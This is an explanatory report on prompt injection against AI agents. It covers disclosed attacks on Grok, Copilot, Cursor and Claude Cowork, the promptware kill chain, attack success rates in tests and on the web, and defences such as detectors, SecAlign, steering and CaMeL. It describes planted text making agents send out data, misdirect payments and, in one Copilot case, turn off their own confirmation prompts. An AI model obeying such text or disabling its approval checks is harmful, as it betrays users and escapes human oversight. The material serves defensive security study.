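Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and didn't answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, and Adversa AI published its account the next day but withheld the payload. xAI had been slow to act on such reports before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes an earlier leak of chat messages through a malicious image. xAI closed that report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

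Adversa AI thinks the attack works partly because models are more likely to follow instructions in the output of their own programs than in text they have fetched. This is plausible, but the company published no comparison with the same instructions in plain text, so the encryption may have helped only by getting them past the filter. Adversa AI also sells a product that blocks such attacks. It used the same technique on Google's Gemini, but as a jailbreak that the user typed in. The technique's success rate on Gemini fell sharply over the summer, and Adversa AI couldn't determine why.

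### Coding agents

An agent that writes software reads a project's repository (the shared store of its code and documents), including issues and comments posted by outsiders. It can often run commands, and it may have access to passwords and keys. An attacker who gets the agent to run a program they chose can install conventional malware and no longer needs the model.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that Schneier and colleagues summarise, lists several attacks of this kind. In one from August 2025, a planted ticket in the task tracker Jira led the coding tool Cursor to send out credentials. The security firm Trail of Bits planted text in a GitHub issue and got GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, to add malicious code that could pass human review. This sabotage needs no outward channel from the agent, because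 the project's own users install the altered code. A flaw in the same assistant, CVE-2025-53773, let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine by planting text in code, an issue or a web page. In December 2025 researchers demonstrated AgentHopper, which spread from one coding agent to the next through Git repositories.

Documentation can also contain injected instructions. Willison describes an attack that the firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity in 2025. A web guide to integrating software contained instructions in one-pixel-high type. The agent collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace, then sent the data out by having a second agent visit a malicious site in a browser.

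Brodt and colleagues report that in January 2026 a planted "skill" file led Anthropic's Claude Cowork to send out the user's files. Users add skill files to extend what an agent can do. SecurityWeek has since reported that injected comments could affect Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot's agents, and that GitHub's Agentic Workflows had a critical flaw of the same type.

### The promptware chain

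Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for these attacks. They call the payloads promptware, malware that consists of a prompt, and divide its operation into seven stages adapted from the "kill chain" that security specialists use to describe conventional intrusions.

Initial access gets the injected instruction into the model's context window. Privilege escalation, here meaning jailbreaking, gets the model to do what its training or system prompt forbids. In reconnaissance, the instruction has the model examine which files and tools it can reach. Human intruders normally do this before breaking in, but an injected instruction can leave it until afterwards, when the model can do the work. Persistence keeps the instruction available for later sessions. The assistant sees a planted email again only if it retrieves the email to answer a question, but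 a planted entry in its memory enters every conversation.

Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions later. In an October 2024 demonstration, a planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly check GitHub issues for new instructions. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other applications or people. In March 2024, the Morris II worm made email assistants copy its payload and private data into new messages, which users then sent to their contacts. The last stage is actions on objective, such as theft, fraud or running malicious code.

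Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 had two or three stages each, whereas at least 21 of the 36 had four or more. Brodt and colleagues interpret this as steady growth in sophistication, but the evidence is mixed, since Morris II already had five stages in March 2024 and no later case on the list has more. Only one case includes reconnaissance, and two include command and control.

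The counting is also generous. EchoLeak is counted as privilege escalation because Copilot automatically mixed outside text with internal data, though nobody jailbroke anything, and as persistence because the email stayed in the mailbox. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so they are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that attackers carry them out. One exception is from November 2024, when someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into transferring $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

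The scheme is more useful as a checklist for defenders. Schneier and colleagues recommend assuming that an attacker will get text into the context window and focusing on the later stages. For example, a company that already filters suspicious emails might still ask whether outside text can change its assistant's memory.

### A new action or a changed detail

The same permissions can allow two different attacks. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) distinguishes tool hijack, in which the agent makes a call the attacker chose, from parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the call the user wanted but with a value from the attacker. In the paper's example of a hijack, a user asks for a summary of some emails, one of which contains an instruction, and the agent sends a message the user never requested. The Grok attack was also a hijack, because summarising a page didn't require opening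 the attacker's address.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and planted text manipulates it into using the contractor's account number instead. A rule against unexpected tool calls wouldn't stop this, because the employee asked for a payment and the assistant is allowed to make one. An approval box would help only if it showed the account number and the employee checked it.

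Manipulation also seems harder to suppress inside the model. Russinovich tested a defence that subtracts a fixed vector from the model's internal state wherever it reads tool results. Across five open models, this largely prevented hijacks but only reduced manipulation. Russinovich's probes detected the decision to follow the injection while the model was reading the planted text in a hijack, but only once it was writing the value in manipulation, so the payment would look normal until the assistant filled in the account number.

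## How often injection succeeds in tests and appears in the wild

EchoLeak and the Grok attack both worked, but individual demonstrations don't show how often such attacks succeed or how often people try them outside a laboratory. Researchers estimate success rates by attacking agents in simulated workplaces, and they look for real attempts by searching the web for planted instructions.

### What a test measures

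A tester gives an agent a user task, such as summarising the morning's email, and plants an injection task in something the agent will read. The injection task might be to send a login code to an outside address, and the attack succeeds if the agent does so. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that pair a user task with an attack, according to Chen and colleagues.

Other tests define success differently. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attackers had at least partial success in most trials, even against leading models. An attack can count as a partial success if the agent starts on the attacker's task and then gets stuck, but it would count as a failure in a test that required the agent to finish. Testers should also check that the agent still does the user's task, because an agent that crashed whenever it opened an email would get a perfect score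 for resisting injection by email.

The choice of attacks can matter even more. Most public test suites use fixed attacks, which developers can study and train against. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how much difference this makes. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest known attack succeeded against it only 11% of the time.

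The institute's staff then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system. Newer models have long since replaced this one, but the jump from 11% to 81% is still a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured only with old attacks.

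### One try or many

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent. Each one fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each of the crooked contractor's emails has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With about 460 emails, the chance rises to 99%.

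Repeated attempts are often not independent. NIST tried each of five injection tasks 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to sending a stranger copies of the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries, whereas the formula for independent tries, applied to 57%, gives almost exactly 100%.

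The formula fails here because 57% is an average over easy and hard tasks. If an attack succeeded about 71% of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average would be 57%. After 25 tries, it would almost certainly have succeeded on the first four but not the fifth, for a success rate of 80%. NIST's real rates were messier, but retrying still helps only on tasks where the attack has some chance of success.

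The assumption of independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, since a contractor who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. But if the company blocks the contractor's address after three odd emails, the other 97 are useless.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much harm the successful attacks could do. One of the tasks with a high success rate in NIST's test was getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. An agent that sent many harmless emails but never ran the program could have had the same average.

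### Figures for 2026 models

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down results by type of work, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported that the attack failed in all 200 attempts when the agent worked in a constrained coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

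If those attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth try. It presumably rose more slowly because some scenarios were much harder to break than others, as in NIST's test. Either the coding result or the last figure would be misleading on its own, by making the problem look solved or the model look defenceless.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the system they target, succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Testers made 200 attempts per scenario, so the risk depends on whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If the figure is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200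 attempts succeeded, attackers succeeded in only about one scenario in 240. The figure covers only coding, which was also where Opus 4.6 did best.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. But Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on Anthropic's own tests of safety in coding and computer use. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to injection than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark.

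All these figures are for one company's models and date from the first half of 2026. A buyer would learn little from comparing them with another laboratory's figures unless both had used the same tasks, attacks, number of tries and safeguards. Even figures from a single company can be hard to compare. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in coding in February, and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, but those percentages aren't enough to tell whether the newer model is more vulnerable or faced a stronger attack.

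Public competitions avoid some of these problems by having the same group of attackers target many models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers one that Gray Swan hosted. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, which were working as coding agents, computer-use agents and agents with other tools. They succeeded against every model at least once.

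That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the attempts averaged about 19,000 per model. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a model would have an 85% chance of being compromised at least once. The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but attacks developed on less robust models were much less likely to work on the more robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do well to develop attacks against a robust one.

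In the LLMail-Inject contest, 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, according to Chen and colleagues. Contestants usually find out whether an attack worked and can try again immediately. An attacker who emails a real company may never learn whether its assistant read the message, so contest success rates may overstate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

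### Injections on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites). That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

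They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Most of the authors wanted to annoy AI systems or keep them away:

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material from being reused | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Getting AI visitors to reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
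| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. The disruptive ones include 157 with destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Another 48 promote a job candidate.

Website operators wrote about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, while only 220 came from visitors' comments and posts. Attackers can plant text in the comment fields of trusted sites, but few seem to have done so in a form this search could catch.

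54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common is a request for a string of random numbers. About 87% are invisible to human visitors. More than half are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and software that passes only the page's text to a model would discard them. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

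Almost all the injections (99%) tell the model to drop its task and do something else, the plain override that works poorly on newer models. The share is this high partly because the researchers searched for phrases that give such orders. They would have missed an injection like the extra question on Howard's algebra quiz, which looked like part of the quiz. They would also have missed most injections in other languages, in images, behind a login or on pages that show the text only to AI visitors, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

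In a test of 100 of the injections, 13 models were asked to summarise the pages containing them, with every page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models followed it most often, in 8% of runs on plain text. Commercial models of undisclosed size followed it in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

Across all the models, injections succeeded most often when the page was supplied as plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% when the models received its HTML code. The code contains clues that a passage is hidden, which plain text lacks. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when the models received the server's entire raw response. But a quarter of those runs ended in errors, largely because the input was too long, so that figure overstates the models' robustness. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

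A bad summary is much less serious than a stolen file, and none of these runs tested whether an agent would go on to use its tools. Still, the injections people put on the web seem far less effective than the ones specialists write for tests.

Google reached a similar view of the attackers in April 2026, after searching several editions of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, and traps for AI visitors, including a page that never finishes loading. There were also a few attempts at data theft, but no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the numbers involved could be small or large. Three months is also a short period, and the set of pages in the archive changes between editions.

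A month earlier Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described 12 cases in more detail. Several had a clear criminal or commercial purpose. Two websites contained instructions for AI systems to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another impersonated a betting company and contained instructions to recommend it as the official site. A spa in Costa Rica instructed AI systems to give it only positive reviews.

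The most elaborate case, from December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. Its page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad screener to approve it, hidden in various ways in case a filter caught some of them. Unit 42 calls this the first real example of an injection aimed at ad review, but knows of no confirmed case where such an attack worked on a deployed system.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively weaponising injection, which fairly describes what some of them intend. But the most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was only to make a model produce irrelevant output. One site asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, but anyone can put a command to delete a database in a web page, and it would work only if an agent had the necessary access and ran the command. Unit 42 gives percentages without a total, and it is part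 of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks.

### Top risk, few incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main risks of software built on language models. In its August 2026 edition, prompt injection came first for the third year running (OWASP, 2026). This was the first edition to take account of recorded incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to ReversingLabs, a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on the incidents alone.

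One could conclude that security specialists are worried about the wrong thing. Injection has been public knowledge since 2022, and companies have since connected language models to many inboxes and files. If injection were easy to profit from, there should be more victims by now. The injections on the web are mostly crude, and commercial models ignore nearly all of them. EchoLeak, the best-known serious flaw, caused no known harm to customers. Many of the loudest warnings also come from companies with a product to sell.

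OWASP answers that "teams fight injection hard", so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This could be true, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking. Effort alone also doesn't seem to keep a risk out of the databases. Companies presumably work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information too, yet Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that leaks, in second place, are the one risk on which the vote and the incidents fully agree.

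A better argument that incidents go unrecorded is that people often discover a leak by finding the data, but the injection that caused it may leave almost no trace, as EchoLeak showed. Even when someone discovers the cause, the incident may be recorded under another heading. Microsoft titled its entry for the Copilot command injection flaw of June 2026 "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Some incidents that OWASP counted as leaks or as excessive agency (its third-ranked risk, in which a system has more power than it needs) may have begun with an injection.

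The web searches are fairly good evidence that serious injection was rare on the open web up to early 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about private mailboxes, shared documents or support tickets. An attacker who wants a company's bids can email the payload to the company, and so has little reason to publish it on a page that anyone can archive. Companies that scan their mailboxes, documents and tickets for injections could settle much of the argument by publishing how many they catch and what the payloads were designed to do.

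## Defences against prompt injection

A company that connects a model to its mailbox can try to make the model less likely to follow instructions planted in emails. It can also assume the model will sometimes follow them and limit what the agent can do. Making the model more resistant is usually easier and doesn't restrict the agent's work, but it can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Limits can rule out some actions completely, but they also stop the agent from doing part of its job.

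### Marking and screening the text

The defences with the least overhead change only what goes into the context window. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes spotlighting as marking or encoding untrusted text so that the model can more easily identify its source. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods add little beyond some extra tokens, and both fail whenever the model follows the planted text despite the marks or the reminder.

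A detector is a separate model, usually a small classifier, that reads incoming text and labels it safe or unsafe. The software then blocks or deletes whatever the detector flags. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. Out of a million emails, it will catch 99 of the 100 injections and flag about 10,000 harmless messages.

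Encoded text can get past detectors too. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which replacing letters with similar-looking digits got injected instructions past commercial detectors up to 100% of the time.

Russinovich compared several defences on the same 180 AgentDojo cases, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still do, relative to the same agent without the defence.

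| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary work retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | (baseline) |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| PromptGuard-2 (detector) | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa (detector) | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 10.9% |

The two detectors that stopped nearly every attack also cut the agent's ordinary work by about half. PromptGuard-2 didn't reduce performance on clean tasks, but when it caught a poisoned message it deleted the whole message, including information the user needed. Russinovich developed CounterSteer, so this comparison isn't neutral, but the trade-off among the detectors doesn't depend on CounterSteer's results.

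### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything in a tool result. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the correct response follows the higher-ranking one. This training adds no computation when the model runs, but an attacker who convincingly imitates the user or the system prompt can get around the ranking.

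SecAlign uses preference training. Each training example is a prompt $x$ with an injection planted in its data, together with a good answer $y^+$ that does the user's task and a bad answer $y^-$ that follows the injection. Training adjusts the model $\pi$ to reduce

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

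Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the good answer more probable, and the bad answer less probable, than $\pi_0$ did.

After Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b this way, none of 161 held-out attacks succeeded, compared with about two-thirds before. The trained model kept about 90% of its ordinary performance on AgentDojo. Only someone with access to a model's parameters can train it this way, and they have to repeat the training for each new model.

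### Steering the model's internal state

CounterSteer leaves the parameters alone and edits the model's internal vectors while it reads. To find the right edit, Russinovich collected pairs of runs that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The difference between the average vectors of the two groups gives a direction, $\hat d$. Many such directions merely accompany the decision to follow an injection without causing it. Russinovich therefore checked that subtracting $\hat d$ made the model follow fewer injections and that adding it made the model follow more. (One of the five models already followed every injection in the test, so the second check was impossible there.)

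When the agent is running, the software replaces the vector $h$ of every token in a tool result, at a few chosen layers, with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma \hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma \hat d \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the model's vectors along $\hat d$. The division keeps the vector's length the same, so only its direction changes. The software edits every tool result this way, so the defence doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

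CounterSteer cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from between 10 and 49% to between 0.6 and 7.9% across the five models. The models kept 93 to 100% of their ordinary performance and ran no slower. Performance fell more when a model had to reason about the edited text. gpt-oss-20b scored 15 percentage points lower on a test of following detailed instructions when the instructions were inside an edited passage, and its summaries of web pages lost some facts. A company that rents a closed model can't add CounterSteer, because it has no access to the model's internal vectors.

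### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published the most damaging test of these defences so far, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but those earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

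Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and uses them to propose more. They ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which show how a small change to the text would affect the model's output. In the second, a language model learned by trial and error to write attacks, with 32 sessions of five tries for each case. The third was an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote promising attacks and another scored them. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

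Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, but the search succeeded against each more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also evaded three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to follow only the instruction part of its input, failed in every case tested. The successful attacks often imitated a system prompt.

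Two of the defences relied on a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. Given that information, it found attacks that told the model to behave normally if it was only summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Attackers beat it by redefining the user's task, for example from judging whether a text was positive to judging whether it was spam.

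On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case. These figures assume an unusually well-equipped attacker. For instance, the search received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing a company wouldn't see. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages aren't comparable. But, like NIST's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results show that a low success rate against known attacks is little reason to trust a defence. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited layer of protection, since they stop some unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

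Researchers have tested later defences against stronger attacks. Russinovich tested the CounterSteer defence with AutoDojo, a program that rewrites each injection based on how the defended agent responds. After six rounds, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 67% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time against the same model defended by CounterSteer. A gradient attack succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, even when the attacker had the exact vector that CounterSteer subtracts.

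Another search tried 48 wordings for each case. It induced an unrequested tool call in 3 of 18 cases and changed a detail of a legitimate call in 13 of 18, mostly with bland corrections that claimed no authority. SecAlign allowed only 1 of 18 such changes, but the wordings resembled its training examples. Six rounds and 48 wordings are also far fewer than Nasr and colleagues tried, and Russinovich did not test longer attacks. Resistance has probably improved, but nobody has shown that it would hold up against a similar effort today.

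### Permissions, approval and the Rule of Two

If a company assumes that the model will be fooled, the simplest precaution is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the tools and permissions its job requires. An agent without an email tool can't email anyone, whatever it reads. But restricting tools can also block ordinary work. The tool filter in Russinovich's comparison stopped every attack but left the agent able to do only 11% of its ordinary tasks.

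The limits have to be in software that the model can't override. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software, so the model could ignore them. Broad software limits can still leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for the agent, allows outgoing email, an injection can make the agent send data out in a plausible-looking message.

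Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, covered that November, turns least privilege into a rule of thumb. An agent working without supervision should do no more than two of the following in one session:

- process untrusted input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change things or communicate outside the system.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised by a person or another reliable check. A mailbox assistant does all three, so the company would have to remove one or have someone approve the assistant's actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last condition also covers damage such as deleting files. Following the rule doesn't guarantee safety. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change a public website, but has no access to private data, satisfies the rule and could still deface the site.

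Human approval takes attention, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who see too many requests start approving all of them. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. The agent must also be unable to turn off the approval step. Kashyap and colleagues report that in the GitHub Copilot flaw that let attackers run commands on a developer's machine, the planted text first got the agent to edit a settings file to turn off confirmations.

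Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, tie each approval to one exact request. Trusted software combines the action, recipient, content, user and session into a fixed form $\mathrm{Canon}(\rho)$ and computes a keyed fingerprint of it:

$$h = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \mathrm{Canon}(\rho))$$

The agent doesn't have the key $k$. Only a separate program can send anything, and it recomputes $h$ just before sending and refuses if the result differs from the approved fingerprint. An injection therefore can't get an invoice approved for one recipient and then send it to another. But if the request already had the wrong recipient when the person or policy approved it, the fingerprint matches and the program sends the invoice.

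### One email through CaMeL

Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reading model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on this split by tracking where each piece of data came from.

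Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Send Dana the bid summary. Her address is in my latest email." The latest email is from the crooked contractor. It gives the contractor's own address as Dana's and tells AI assistants to forward all the rival bids as well. The planning model writes a short program from the employee's request alone. This simplified version adapts an example from Willison's post on CaMeL:

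```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Dana's address", message)
summary = open_file("bid summary")
send_email(to=address, attachment=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it.

1. The interpreter fetches the email, which the company's policy always allows, and tags it as untrusted. The planning model doesn't see the text.
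2. The reading model receives the email. It can't forward the rival bids, because it has no tools and no line of the program forwards them. But it may believe the contractor and return the wrong address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
3. The interpreter opens the bid summary and tags it as private, with a list of permitted readers.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy, which allows the assistant to email private files only to trusted recipients. The address came from an untrusted email and isn't among the company's known contacts, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee to confirm it.

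The two-model split alone would have prevented the theft of the rival bids but not the misdirected summary. The interpreter blocked the summary because of where the address came from, so it didn't matter how persuasively the contractor wrote. For the same reason, it would have blocked the summary if a genuine email had supplied a new address for Dana.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write the inheritance of tags as a rule. They rank sources from most to least trusted, and a value computed from several others gets the least trusted label among them:

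$$\mathrm{label}\big(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big) = \max_i \mathrm{label}(x_i)$$

Their system applies this rule to the program before running it. It would detect that the fourth line can send a file to an untrusted address, reject the program without calling any tool, and report the path that broke the policy to the planning model so that the model could write a better program. This saves time, but the check simplifies loops and can reject some safe programs. CaMeL's runtime checks are still needed because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, may be known only while the program runs.

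### What CaMeL costs

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that CaMeL eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2 and no policies, it completed 66.7% of the tasks without attacks. With policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed 37.5% of the tasks. Garby and colleagues also cite another group's test, in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks.

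Both groups were presenting rival systems, and 16 or 21 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Still, Garby and colleagues' explanation is convincing. Some tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill, and a strict policy does not allow untrusted data to determine where money goes. The two-model split stops many attacks without any policies, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task.

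CaMeL also fails to protect information that its tracking misses. Garby and colleagues describe a way for a program to leak whether a customer's balance is high. The program first records that the customer is rich, then changes the record if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never tags the record as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

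Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap that appears when agents call other agents. One agent read a database of job applicants that contained planted text. A coordinating agent included the result in its instructions to a third agent, which treated the whole message as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL without policies. Passing untrusted data through a separate channel closed the gap. The researchers' full set of tests rarely triggered it. Across those tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channel. The extra protection made the agents complete fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

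Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepared in advance for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie banner. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

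Long-running agents also have to keep the tags intact when they merge stored memories. In tests cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits that its source had placed on its use. A summary could instead inherit the lowest trust level among its sources, but then one email from a stranger would make the summary of a week's work untrusted.

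### Less restrictive designs

Several systems from 2026 try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. RANDORI, by Garby and colleagues, lets the planning model mark which untrusted values the program may act on before the agent has read any untrusted text. The agent can then do tasks such as paying a bill from a file again, but any value marked this way bypasses the policy. The planning model also tests its program on made-up data before running it for real.

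AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, gives each tool result to a separate worker agent with its own context window. The worker can return only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a date and an amount, and ordinary software checks the format. The main agent can therefore change its plan as it learns more without reading the original text. CaMeL doesn't allow such changes. Isolation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and adding checks on the workers' own tool calls reduced it to 0.78%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 4.25%. A worker can still return a false date or amount in the right format.

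SecureClaw also hides private data from the agent. The agent receives a short summary and a reference number, and only the program that carries out approved actions can exchange the number for the real document. This reduces leaks through messages between agents, which a check on the final email would miss. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for such leaks, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3%.

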